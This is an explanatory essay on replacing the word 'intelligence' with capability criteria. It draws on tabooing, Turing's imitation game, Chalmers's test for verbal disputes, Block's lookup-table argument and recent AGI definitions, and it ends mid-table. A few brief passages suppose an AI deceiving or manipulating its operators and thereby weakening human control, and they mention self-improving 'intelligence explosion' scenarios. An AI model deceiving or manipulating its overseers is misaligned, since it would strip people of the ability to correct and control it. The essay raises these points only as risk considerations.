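# Can the word "intelligence" be replaced by a test of what a machine can do?

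## What does it mean to drop the word "intelligence"?

Arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) often turn into arguments about the word "intelligence". Some people use it to mean the ability to solve problems, while others mean understanding or consciousness. Two people can argue about whether a machine could ever be intelligent without either saying what they expect such a machine to do. One proposed remedy is to replace the word with a capability criterion, which is a condition stated only in terms of what a machine can do.

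Criteria of this kind date back to at least 1965. Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* quotes the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who forecast that year that machines would be capable of "any work a man can do" within twenty years. Many people would now call such a machine artificial general intelligence, or AGI. That label has many competing definitions, most of them about matching people across a wide range of tasks. A plainer version is the regular-person criterion, which a machine meets if it can do at least everything a regular person can do.

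That wording comes from a January 2011 exchange on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the risks of advanced AI. In *Link*, XiXi had pointed the forum to Greg Fish's blog post *why training a.i. isn't like training your pets* (2011), which criticised the Singularity Institute, an organisation that warned about the dangers of powerful AI. Fish thought its writers treated computers too much like living things with wants of their own. He accepted that an AI in charge of logistics might start hoarding ethanol, but argued that the cause would be a bug or a bad sensor, and that someone with access to the controls could fix the sensor or override the command.

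Fish then joined the forum discussion. When a commenter told him that the Institute's argument was about what happens once machines have human-level intelligence, he asked what defined that level. He pointed out that people have trouble measuring or even defining their own intelligence. He said a computer could already ace almost any general knowledge test in a tiny fraction of the time a person would need, if someone told it how to search for the answers. He asked whether that made it as intelligent as an academically gifted person, and whether its speed made it superhuman.

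The reply came from a user who, to judge by two other participants' remarks, was JoshuaZ. The definition might be a red herring, JoshuaZ wrote. Fish could "taboo" the words "intelligent" and "intelligence" and speak simply of a computer that can do "at least everything a regular person can do". The issue, the reply went on, "is what happens after one has a machine that reaches that point". (Fish's first response was that regular people already fit the description.)

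The proposal gives Fish a threshold that he could in principle check without first settling what intelligence is. But it leaves open what happens after a machine crosses that threshold. The machine could design much better machines within a year, or it could do clerical work for decades. Anyone who expects one outcome rather than the other needs a further premise. The phrase "human-level intelligence" probably made that premise easy to miss, because many people already associate intelligence with the power to change the world.

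### How tabooing works

Tabooing a disputed word means barring it from a discussion and saying what one meant by it in other words. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Taboo Your Words*, took the name from Hasbro's party game Taboo, in which a player gets a partner to guess a word without saying it or any of the five related words on the card.

His main example is the old puzzle about a tree that falls in a deserted forest. Albert says it makes a sound and Barry says it does not, so they appear to contradict each other. If the word "sound" is banned, each man has to state the test he was applying. Albert's test is whether the event generates acoustic vibrations, and Barry's is whether it generates auditory experiences. Both can accept that the tree produced vibrations and that nobody heard them, so they have nothing left to argue about. If they then disagreed about "acoustic vibrations", they could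 ban that term too and speak of pressure waves in a material medium, and if "wave" caused trouble, they could write down the wave equation.

Some disagreements remain after a word is dropped, and dropping it can reveal them. Suppose Albert and Barry both call Socrates "human", but Albert expects him to die after drinking hemlock and Barry expects him to live. They agree on the word but disagree about what will happen. Yudkowsky suspected that the same was true of AI. He guessed that if a group of futurists were asked whether AI will arrive within thirty years, at least half would say yes and congratulate one another on agreeing. If they then had to describe what they expect to see without words like "computers" or "think", their expectations might turn out to conflict.

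Disputes about machine intelligence include both types. Two people who agree on every move a chess program will make, but disagree about whether to call it intelligent, are like Albert and Barry arguing about the tree. People who disagree about whether a machine with all of an ordinary person's abilities would soon surpass everyone are in the hemlock case, and changing the words they use won't settle their disagreement.

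The discussion under Yudkowsky's post also raised several practical limits of the technique. A reader called PK asked for an explanation of "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for an AI that is good for humanity, without the word "friendly". The answer used the terms "optimization process" and "shared strong attractors" in human aspiration, so PK asked for those to be removed as well. Yudkowsky conceded that tabooing fails when an idea needs preliminaries that the listener lacks, as calculus does for someone who knows no algebra. Another reader observed that Albert and Barry might mean different plants by "hemlock", one a herb of the carrot family and the other a coniferous tree. The word to ban would then be "hemlock", but it is not obvious how either man would know that.

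Luke Muehlhauser (2011), in *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"*, applied the method to the word itself. He started from seventy-one definitions of intelligence that the researcher Shane Legg had collected. Their common features suggest that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Muehlhauser saw a problem with this. If Bill Gates gave him ten billion dollars, he could achieve far more goals in far more places, yet hardly anyone would say that he had become more intelligent. So he divided by the means available:

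intelligence = optimization power ÷ resources used

Optimization power here means an agent's ability to achieve its goals across many environments. Muehlhauser calls the whole ratio "efficient cross-domain optimization". Watson, the program that beat people at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, does poorly by this standard because it cannot do things like find its own electricity.

After making the substitution, Muehlhauser went back to writing "intelligence" because it is shorter, and asked readers to think of the longer phrase whenever they saw it. This conflicts with Yudkowsky's post, which advised describing observable behaviour and inner mechanisms instead of adopting any single new term. Readers who keep seeing the old word can easily return to its old associations. Muehlhauser's ratio is also a matter of degree, whereas the regular-person criterion sets a threshold at which a machine qualifies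 and leaves aside what produces its abilities. He offers no way to measure either quantity in the ratio.

### Turing's replacement of a question

The earliest well-known move of this kind is Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing began with the question "Can machines think?" and declined to define its terms. He argued that if their meaning lay in how people commonly use them, a Gallup poll would be the way to answer the question, which he thought absurd. He replaced the original question with one about a game.

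In the imitation game, an interrogator sits in a separate room from a man and a woman and exchanges typewritten messages with both. The man tries to make the interrogator misidentify them, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Then a machine takes the man's part. Turing's new question was whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as when the game was played with a man and a woman. Because the messages are typed, the interrogator can't judge by appearance or voice, so the game draws what Turing called a "fairly sharp line" between a person's physical and intellectual capacities.

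Turing's new question was considerably more precise than the original, which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questions. Experimenters can test that prediction whatever their views on what thinking is.

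Turing also saw that the game might be unfair. A machine might lose because its thinking, though it deserves the name, is very different from a person's. He called this objection very strong, but answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play satisfactorily. Success in the game is therefore at most a sufficient condition for thinking, and failure shows little. The regular-person criterion is lopsided in the same way, because a machine that falls short of it on a few abilities may still be remarkable or dangerous.

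Turing also didn't think that he could drop the old question completely. He wrote that opinions would differ on whether the substitution was appropriate, and that one had to listen to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes his new question as more precise than the old one and "somehow related" to it, and philosophers have disagreed ever since about what the relation is. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* sets out three readings, which can lead people to draw different conclusions from the same result. On the first, thinking is nothing more than behaving as if one thinks. On the second, success in the game is evidence that the machine imitates or reproduces the relevant features of a thinking brain. On the third, whether a machine thinks depends partly on how people react to it. Turing's 1948 remark that intelligence is an "emotional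 concept" gives this last reading some support.

### Reasons for dropping the word, and the example of fire

Some people concerned with catastrophic risks from AI give a narrower form of this advice, which is to say "capabilities" or "competence" when discussing risk. One reason is that people define intelligence differently, and some dismiss the risks because the term has no settled definition. Another is that many people connect intelligence with consciousness or human-like emotion, neither of which a system needs in order to do harm. The word also lets people respond each time a system does something impressive by saying that it lacks "true intelligence" or "real understanding", although the worry was about what the system can do. Finally, people tend to associate intelligence with being good at mathematics more than with being good at politics, but skill at manipulating others may matter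 more than mathematical skill to whether anyone can keep control of a system.

The advice is deliberately limited to discussions of catastrophic risk, on the ground that a system could be dangerous without understanding anything in the fuller sense. Researchers who want to build systems with real understanding, or to find out whether existing systems have it, can still use the word, since those are worthwhile questions. This limit seems sensible because someone planning for a machine that can deceive its operators needs to know how well it deceives them, and can learn that without settling whether it has an inner life.

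A participant in the 2011 exchange took the opposite view, that nobody needed to replace or define the word. People reasoned about fire before they understood it. They knew it was hot and consumed some things, and those beliefs were true and useful. On this view, intelligence is likewise a real phenomenon that people do not fully understand, and it makes sense to talk about a computer having it at a human level.

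Fish answered that without a working definition one is likely to be "barking up the wrong tree". Early people had something to work with when it came to fire, since they knew not to touch it and how to make it by rubbing dry sticks together or striking a spark onto straw. He also denied saying that discussion was meaningless until someone produced a definition. He wanted criteria to compare with existing machines, to see how far off the benchmarks were.

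The items on Fish's list are observable marks and a recipe, with no theory of combustion behind them, so people can evidently reason well without a theory. But those people agreed about which things were fires. Intelligence has clear cases too, since nobody doubts that people have more of it than termites. A program that aces a knowledge test by looking up the answers is not a clear case, though, and people most need the word to be reliable when they apply it to machines. The fire comparison therefore supports talking about intelligence before science has explained it, but gives much less support to resting an argument on "human-level" machines when the people arguing would disagree about which machines qualify.

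### Three uses of the word

When Fish asked for criteria, a participant suggested that the relevant dimension of intelligence was a machine's ability to design and examine itself as its human designers do. Fish immediately agreed that a system that could be its own architect and hold useful design meetings with its builders would count as human-level intelligent. The participant corrected him, saying that such a machine need not be at human level in all respects. Self-design was just the characteristic that mattered for an "intelligence explosion", the idea that a machine able to improve its own design could set off a rapid series of further improvements.

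Fish and the other participant had agreed on a sentence, but Fish wanted to use it to classify a system, and the other participant wanted it as a premise for an argument about the future. People also use the word "intelligence" to predict what else a system can do. A substitute that serves one of these purposes may not help with the others.

A capability criterion is attractive for classification because two people can apply it without agreeing on what intelligence is. They must still accept that performance is what counts, and Fish himself was not fully satisfied with that. Elsewhere in the thread, he complained that equations proposed for measuring machine intelligence recorded how many answers were right but not how the machine had reached them. Someone with that concern will want to know more than whether a machine passed.

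Fish asked why anyone would build a "Human 2.0" if all they wanted was a machine that understood speech. Another participant doubted that a machine could handle language at a human level without a fairly rich model of the world, and pointed to Fish's own comment. Fish had typed "It's" where he almost certainly meant "Isn't", and a system would need considerable knowledge to notice. If that is right, skill with language is evidence of other abilities, much as a job candidate's good answers are evidence about work the interviewer never mentioned. A bare list of abilities supports no such inference. The regular-person criterion also depends on one. It demands every ability at once, but no examiner can test them all, so any verdict rests on a sample and on some reason to generalise from it.

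JoshuaZ's reply placed the real issue in the argument about the future. The familiar form of that argument is that machines reach human-level intelligence, apply it to their own design, and so become more intelligent. If the regular-person criterion replaces the first step, the second no longer follows, because most regular people could not redesign an AI system. A machine could do everything they can do and still lack the ability this argument depends on. One participant in the thread remarked that an AI as smart as people, but with no understanding of how it worked, would be unlikely to improve itself explosively.

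## Does a new criterion end the disagreement or move it?

Replacing the word "intelligence" helps only if the word was causing the disagreement. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers describes a procedure for checking this, which is a more careful form of the tabooing that Yudkowsky recommended.

Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a term means. To test for this, they stop using the term and any undisputed synonyms. They then look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. If they find one, they had something substantive to argue about and can now do so directly. If they can't, the dispute was almost certainly about the word.

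Much depends on what counts as "part of" the original dispute. Under Chalmers's working rule, a new sentence is part of it if two reasonable people who came to agree that the new sentence is true would both accept the old one, and if they came to agree that it is false, would both reject the old one. He adds that this link must not depend on the meaning of the disputed word. Two people arguing about whether Pluto is a planet might also disagree about whether astronomers should respect tradition. Settling that second disagreement could settle what they call Pluto, but they would learn nothing about Pluto itself.

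### Two arguments about a chatbot

Suppose Maya says that a chatbot is intelligent and Tom says it isn't. They have read the same transcripts and agree on everything it can do, including how often it makes things up. They agree to stop saying "intelligent" and "smart". Tom then says that the chatbot doesn't understand what it writes, so they stop using "understand" too. If Tom means that the chatbot would miss a contradiction planted in a long contract, Maya already agrees. If they also agree on every other sentence he tries, their dispute was only about words.

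Tom might mean instead that the chatbot has no experiences, while Maya thinks it has some. Then they do disagree about something, but no list of the chatbot's abilities will settle it, because they already agree on the list. They may also find it hard to restate the point without words like "experience" or "conscious". Chalmers allows that a few terms may express concepts so basic that people can't state the issue without them. In those cases, being unable to rephrase the dispute doesn't show that it was verbal. His example is a language whose only moral word is "good". Its speakers could disagree about morality and have no other way to say so.

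Now suppose that Maya and Tom expect the chatbot to fail at different tasks. Maya thinks it will slip up on long sums but could reorganise a bakery's deliveries after a road closes. Tom thinks it will get the sums right and make a mess of the deliveries. Without the word "intelligent", they can still disagree about the sentence "It can reorganise the deliveries." If Tom would call the chatbot intelligent after seeing it succeed, and Maya would give up her claim after seeing it fail, that sentence is part of their dispute by Chalmers's rule. They can give the chatbot a map with a closed road and see what it does. (If Tom watches it succeed and still says no, the deliveries weren't his real objection, and they need to look for another sentence.)

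A capability criterion is most useful to people in the second situation, because it lets them settle their disagreement with a test. In the first situation, a test would tell them nothing new, even though they are arguing about the same sentence. Chalmers therefore holds that a dispute is verbal for particular people, given what else they agree on, and that no question is verbal in itself. So nobody can dismiss the whole debate about machine intelligence as a quarrel over words.

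Chalmers offers the procedure as a rule of thumb, not a definition of a verbal dispute. In *Merely Verbal Disputes and Common Ground*, Miller (2023) proposes a different account, based on what the parties to a conversation take for granted. He argues that it sorts cases better and makes sense of people playing devil's advocate. For arguments about machines, the practical advice is probably much the same on either account.

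Chalmers has a special version of his method for disputes of the form "What is X?". Each side's answer gets its own label, and the parties ask what they still disagree about when they use only the labels. Let intelligence-1 be the ability to give right answers and intelligence-2 the ability to work them out without having seen them before. Two people might agree that a machine has the first but not the second, and still disagree about whether intelligence-1 is enough to run a hospital. That disagreement would be worth arguing about. If they disagree only about which of the two is really intelligence, Chalmers thinks little depends on the answer unless they are interested in the word itself. He advises dropping the question "What is X?" and asking what job one wanted X to do, and then what could do that job.

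### When the test becomes the definition

Someone who wants to end the argument for good could define intelligence as whatever a certain test measures. The physicist Percy Bridgman set out the general doctrine, operationalism, in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927). He held that a concept means nothing more than a set of operations, so the concept of length is just the steps people take to measure it. The psychologist Edwin Boring had already applied the idea to intelligence in 1923, when he wrote that intelligence is what the tests test. He meant this as a narrow starting point for a rigorous discussion of testing.

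The classic objection is that if a test defines intelligence, it cannot be a bad test. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block raises this objection to the view that being intelligent just means passing Turing's imitation game. On that view, it is absurd to ask whether a machine that passed is really intelligent, or to suggest that a machine failed for an irrelevant reason, such as a power cut halfway through.

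Operationalism also multiplies concepts. Bridgman accepted that measuring length with rods and measuring it with light signals gives, strictly speaking, two concepts of length. By the same reasoning, psychologists who replace ten badly worded questions in an intelligence test have started measuring something else instead of improving their measure of intelligence.

Definitions of AGI already show this pattern. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares proposals that measure performance across many tasks, resemblance to the mental profile of a well-educated adult, and efficiency in learning new skills. It argues that these are three different quantities, not three estimates of one. A strict operationalist cannot say which measure is best, because on that view there is no further concept for them to measure.

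Block describes a partial repair that identifies intelligence with the capacity to pass the test instead of with passing it. A failure is then only evidence that the capacity is missing, and a pass could be a fluke. The regular-person criterion already has this form, because it concerns what a machine can do and not how it did on a particular day, so anyone who uses it can say that an examiner got the result wrong. The repair doesn't help with the choice of tasks. If intelligence means only the capacity to do those tasks, someone who thinks they are the wrong ones still has no way to say so.

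The philosopher Rudolf Carnap's idea of explication allows for that complaint. In an explication, someone replaces a vague everyday concept with a more exact one for some purpose. The new concept should stay reasonably close to the old one, but people judge it mainly by how exact and useful it is. For example, people in the same room disagree about whether it is warm, and a thermometer gives them a temperature instead. Physicists kept the concept of temperature because they could use it to state laws that they couldn't state in terms of feeling warm. They can also say that a thermometer is faulty, or that one temperature scale is more useful than another.

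Turing's move looks more like explication than operationalism. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his introduction to a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper, finds no textual evidence that Turing meant the imitation game as a definition, and notes that in 1952 Turing expressly denied wanting to define thinking. Aguilera Briones also uses explication for AGI, asking what a concept of AGI would need in order to do its job, which is close to Chalmers's advice about jobs.

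If we treat JoshuaZ's proposal as an explication, it is open to criticism in a way that Boring's slogan isn't. The proposal is good if "everything a regular person can do" is exact enough to apply and if knowing that a machine can do all of it helps people predict what comes next, but it could fail either condition.

### Right answers from a lookup table

A capability criterion leaves out how a machine produces its answers. Block's paper contains the best-known argument that this is a mistake, at least if the criterion is meant to capture what people mean by intelligence.

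Block asks the reader to imagine every conversation that people could type in an hour. The number is huge but finite, because a typist can type only so many characters in that time. A large, well-funded team picks out all the conversations in which one party's replies are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say. It then loads the collection into a simple machine. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second line. When the judge answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three lines and prints the fourth.

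For an hour, this machine would give sensible replies to anything the judge could type, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun and put it in. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and who would seem like a genius to anyone watching only one board.

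Block claims only that at least one way of producing sensible behaviour, looking up the responses, doesn't count as intelligence. He doesn't require a machine to work the way people do. He imagines Martians who trade with humans and write for their journals but turn out to have very different mental machinery, and he says it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

Block also argues that the trick isn't limited to typing. A robot's senses could deliver only finitely many distinct inputs in a given time, so programmers could in principle list a response to each possible sequence. Such a robot could have every behavioural capacity that people have. It would therefore fully meet the regular-person criterion, but on his view it would have no intelligence of its own.

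Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had raised the same difficulty in 1956, in a passage that Copeland quotes. They saw an advantage in defining thinking by outward behaviour, but pointed out that a machine with a complete "dictionary" of responses would satisfy Turing's definition. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, quotes their conclusion that a definition of thinking must involve something about how the machine arrives at its responses.

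Copeland answers that nobody could build the table. If a judge may type messages of up to 500 characters, McDermott's limit, there are more than 10⁷⁰⁰ possible opening messages using only twenty-six letters and a space, and the machine needs a reply to each. Copeland argues that the example shows only that an unthinking machine could pass in an imaginary world very unlike this one. Such a machine would refute a definition of thinking, because a definition has to hold in every possible world, but Turing needed only a test that works in the actual world.

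McDermott disputes the claim that the table would be unintelligent even if it existed. If scientists one day wrote a program that models a human mind, a programmer could speed it up by automatic steps that replace calculation with stored results, until only a table remained. No one would have to think of the replies. McDermott argues that anyone who credits the original program with mental states should credit the table with them too. But he excludes from the start any table that people fill in by acting out the conversations, which is roughly how Block's programmers make theirs. His argument therefore shows that someone can't tell from the table alone that no intelligence is involved, but not that Block was wrong about the table he described.

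Another reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that Block's machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. If that is right, the example gives us reason to describe more fully what a machine does, but no reason to look inside it. This position is harder to defend for Block's robot, which by stipulation has every behavioural capacity that people have.

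### Impact and prediction

Someone worried about what machines will do to the world may not care who wins this argument. Chalmers (2010) takes that view in *The Singularity*, which considers whether machines could go on designing ever more intelligent machines. He thinks Block's objection fails, but he also offers a way to avoid it, which is to measure intelligence wholly by behaviour, including what a system would do in situations that haven't come up. He writes that systems that produce apparently superintelligent outputs "will have a transformative impact on the rest of the world" whether or not they are truly intelligent or conscious.

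This seems right about impact. A better battery works just as well whether the machine that designed it reasoned its way to the design or found it in a table. A firm that loses all its contracts to a machine's bids is harmed just as much if the bids came from a lookup. The regular-person criterion can therefore safely leave out how the machine works when measuring impact.

Examiners see only a sample of a machine's answers, and what they can infer from it depends a great deal on how the machine got them. Suppose two machines each answer a hundred questions correctly, one by retrieving stored answers and the other by working them out. Only the second gives examiners much reason to expect a correct answer to a new question.

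Fish made this point when he complained about equations that counted only right answers. In the thread under XiXi's post, he said he had suggested to Legg a way to track how much a machine was learning for itself. Block's machine doesn't have this problem within its hour, because its makers have covered every possible question. This is never true of real machines, so the complaint applies more strongly to them than to Block's imaginary one.

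Chalmers himself gives a reason to take the complaint seriously later in the same paper, where he warns that abilities which go together in people may not go together in artificial systems. An employer can draw conclusions from a job interview because of long experience with people. An examiner who knows nothing about how a new kind of machine works has much less basis for drawing conclusions about it.

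Examiners can reduce the problem without looking inside the machine by writing new questions whose answers nobody could have stored. McDermott attributes another remedy to Dowe and Hajek, which is to require that the program be of reasonable size. A program too small to hold all the answers has to work some of them out, so it must contain something more compact and general than a list. This second remedy partly concedes Block's point, because a program's size is not part of its behaviour. The concession seems sensible, because people will usually need to know something about how a machine works to say with confidence whether it can do everything a regular person can do, even though that is a question about behaviour.

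### Disagreements about value

Even perfect knowledge of a machine's behaviour might not end the argument. In 1956, the philosopher W. B. Gallie called concepts such as art and democracy "essentially contested". To call a country a democracy is partly to praise it. People who care most about elections will apply the word differently from people who care most about equality, and each group knows this about the other. More facts about the country won't make them agree, because they disagree about which facts matter most.

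Aguilera Briones argues that "intelligence" and "general intelligence" meet several of Gallie's conditions. Both terms are partly evaluative, cover many things at once and remain open to revision when new cases turn up. Rival groups also know that others use the terms differently. The paper leaves open whether the terms meet all of the conditions, including whether the rivals recognise a shared model case. It relies only on the prediction that further evidence about what machines can do won't by itself end the dispute.

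Its example is the argument that began in 2023, when a research team claimed to see "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in an early version of a leading model. According to Aguilera Briones, people largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether that amounted to general intelligence.

Chalmers's procedure may show that this dispute is more than verbal, although it resembles Maya and Tom's first argument, which was verbal. If the two sides stopped using the term "general intelligence", they could still disagree about whether competent work in fifty subjects is a greater achievement than learning one unfamiliar subject quickly. That judgement probably led at least some of them to accept or reject the label. If so, their dispute was partly about what is worth valuing in a mind, and they can have it without using the word "intelligence".

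Replacing the word "intelligence" with a capability criterion can leave the same disagreement in place. Aguilera Briones points out that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" depends on unstated choices about which humans, which tasks, and what help and effort to allow. The regular-person criterion depends on them too. For example, people make a judgement about which human abilities count whether they exclude comforting a frightened child because it isn't an intellectual task, or include it and so decide that a machine that can do nearly all paid office work falls short.

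These choices can decide the verdict. Aguilera Briones took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against several families of definition using sources from 2024 and 2025. Definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on psychological profile or on efficiency of learning did not, and economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that machines were replacing workers. The exercise illustrates how people who count different achievements can reach different verdicts on the same machine, but it is not an independent test, because the author alone chose and scored the definitions.

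For some purposes, people can settle the choices by asking what they want the criterion for, as Carnap's approach suggests. An economist forecasting unemployment should include driving and lifting, while someone forecasting the pace of AI research can leave them out. They would use different criteria, and neither would be mistaken.

This works less well when a single verdict has consequences for everyone. Chalmers notes that people can't set a word aside when a law or contract depends on it, such as when a court has to decide whether a killing was murder. Aguilera Briones observes that regulations and contracts can refer to AGI in this way. The parties could replace the label with a list of tasks, which would be easier to check. But they would have to agree on the tasks, and those who gain from an early verdict will favour a different list from those who gain from a late one.

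## What must a machine do to match a regular person?

Anyone testing a machine against the regular-person criterion first has to make the choices that Aguilera Briones pointed out: which people, which tasks, and what help and effort to allow. They also have to decide how much the machine may cost and how often it may fail. JoshuaZ left all of this open in a forum comment, and people who have tried to write exact definitions have chosen differently from one another.

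### Which person?

The easier way for a machine to match a regular person is to do everything that one particular ordinary person can do, such as a bus driver named Carol who never learned to cook. A harder standard requires every ability that is common among people. The machine would then have to cook, because most adults can.

The hard reading asks for more than it seems to. Suppose there are twenty common skills, that 80% of adults have each one, and that having one skill makes a person no more or less likely to have another. The share of adults who have all twenty is

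0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012

or about 1%. The average adult has sixteen. A machine with all twenty would match a composite person, who has every ability that is common among people although almost no real person has them all.

Independence is an unrealistic assumption. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the true share is probably higher than 1%. If the same 80% of adults had every skill on the list, the composite person would be quite ordinary. But a full list of human abilities would have far more than twenty items, and many of them, like cooking and arithmetic, are barely related, so fewer people could do everything on it.

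Percentiles can hide the same problem. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing a system and a large sample of people on ten mental faculties, such as attention, reasoning and social cognition. They describe a system that scores above the human median on all ten as matching at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but if the faculties were independent, only about one person in 1,024 would score above the median on all ten.

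The choice of population can also change the result. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), an earlier Google DeepMind paper, compares a machine only with adults who have the skill in question, so the comparison group for English writing would be people who are literate and fluent in English. For example, a machine that knows twenty words of Welsh knows more Welsh than the median adult worldwide but far less than the median Welsh speaker.

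Even after choosing which people to compare a machine with, there is no natural threshold for matching them. In the comments on the forum post *Taboo "human-level intelligence"*, one reader took the term to mean the level of the average person, and another took it to mean anything above the bottom tenth of people. The post's author asked why overtaking 50% of humanity should matter more than passing an IQ of 95 or 107, since risk doesn't seem to jump suddenly at any of these points.

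### Which tasks, and on what terms?

Regular people tie shoelaces and carry shopping upstairs, so a machine would need a body to match them literally. Morris and colleagues treat physical skill as a bonus, not a requirement, noting that machines' physical abilities seem to lag behind their other abilities. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, object that physical tasks are no harder to measure than mental ones, and that ranking the mental above the physical is a value judgement. They have a point, because machines' weakness at physical tasks is no reason to leave those tasks off a list of what people can do.

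The word "can" is also ambiguous. Someone who has never driven can't drive today, but could probably learn within months. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI partly by whether a machine must do a task straight away or only be able to learn it. Including what people could learn makes the list of tasks far longer, because many regular people could become electricians or nurses with a few years of training. An examiner who includes learnable tasks therefore needs to limit the training allowed, for example to two weeks of instruction.

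Tools raise a similar difficulty. Burnell and colleagues point out that if a system can search the internet, a test of its memory for historical events only measures its ability to search. They generally advise testing the whole system with its built-in tools and giving people the same tools. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues are more suspicious of such help. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), they call a system's reliance on search a "capability contortion", meaning that one strength is covering for a weakness, in this case poor memory. Someone who wants a machine to staff a library desk can ignore the difference between memory and search, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what the machine will do when search doesn't help.

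A machine's speed and cost matter too. Burnell and colleagues note that a system that books a flight in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. A machine that used $10,000 of electricity to answer each phone call could do a receptionist's work in some sense, but no employer would replace a receptionist with it. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that anyone who claims AGI should state a budget for computing, memory, practice, time and tools.

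Reliability is easy to overlook because a high success rate on single tasks can turn into a low one on a long job. Suppose a machine succeeds 99% of the time on each of 100 tasks, and that its failures are independent. The chance that it completes all of them is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If the tasks are separate exam questions, the machine's average mark is 99 out of 100, and its 37% chance of a perfect score hardly matters. If they are steps in moving a company's payroll to a new system, and one wrong step ruins the result, the machine fails nearly two times in three. It would need to be about 99.3% reliable at each step to have an even chance of finishing, and about 99.95% to finish 95% of the time.

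People make mistakes too, but they often notice them. A payroll clerk who gets each step right 99% of the time and fixes nine out of ten mistakes is effectively 99.9% reliable per step, and will complete a 100-step job correctly about 90% of the time. A machine that is as accurate on each step but doesn't catch its mistakes will do much worse at the whole job. To test whether a machine can do what the clerk does, examiners should measure how often each completes the job correctly.

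### Four definitions compared

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, a leading AI researcher, suggested replacing Turing's imitation game with an "employment test". Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes him as saying that to pass, a machine must be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do. Progress is the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. The jobs Nilsson listed in lecture slides included manual work, such as housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper, as well as receptionist and computer programmer.

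Nilsson's test comes with a pass mark, because employers already decide what counts as acceptable work. But it leaves out unpaid things that nearly everyone does, such as looking after their own children. A machine that passed in full would also be far more capable than any regular person, since hardly anyone could work as a programmer, a financial examiner and a roofer's helper. The fraction of jobs a machine can do also depends on whether people count occupations or workers. Receptionist is only one occupation on the list, but a great many people do that work.

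Morris and colleagues replace the single threshold with a grid. One side separates narrow systems from general ones, which can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The other side has levels of performance:

- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
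- Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

A level below these covers things that aren't AI, such as a calculator. A general system gets a level if it performs at that level on most tasks, so a "Competent AGI" may still fail at some things that nearly everyone can do. In September 2023 the paper rated the leading chatbots "Emerging AGI". Its ratings depend on what a system has shown it can do, whether or not anyone uses it, because legal or social obstacles could keep a capable machine out of use.

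A regular person is hard to place on this scale. Most adults are skilled at reading but not at bookkeeping, so the regular-person criterion probably lies between "Emerging" and "Competent". The grid also has only two degrees of breadth. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this in 2025 and proposed five, the highest being a system that can do the entire range of human cognitive tasks.

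Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses wording close to JoshuaZ's. On the company's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025), he used the term "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent with at least the mental abilities typical of people. He gave nearly the same definition earlier on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Legg distinguishes this from "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as devising a new scientific theory or composing a symphony.

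Morris and colleagues, who include Legg, point out that Legg's definition leaves open "what tasks?" and "which people?". A paper Legg wrote with Burnell and others answers both questions more fully. Between them, the definition and the two papers compare machines with skilled adults, people in general and adults who finished secondary school. A machine could match one of these groups without matching the others.

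| Definition | Who the machine is compared with | Tasks | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test | People who do each job | Paid jobs, including physical ones | Acceptable work |
| "Competent AGI" (Morris and colleagues) | Adults with the relevant skill | Most non-physical tasks, including learning | 50th percentile |
| Legg's "minimal AGI" | People in general | Cognitive things people typically do | Not stated |
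| Burnell and colleagues | Adults with secondary education | Ten mental faculties | None; the result is a profile |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Ten mental abilities | 100% |

### The ten abilities and their scores

Hendrycks and colleagues went furthest in defining a numerical standard. They count a system as AGI if it at least matches a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". To specify the abilities involved, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. Psychologists built the theory from about a century of statistical work on which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Each of ten broad abilities counts for 10% of a total score, and 100% means AGI.

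| Ability (10% each) | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
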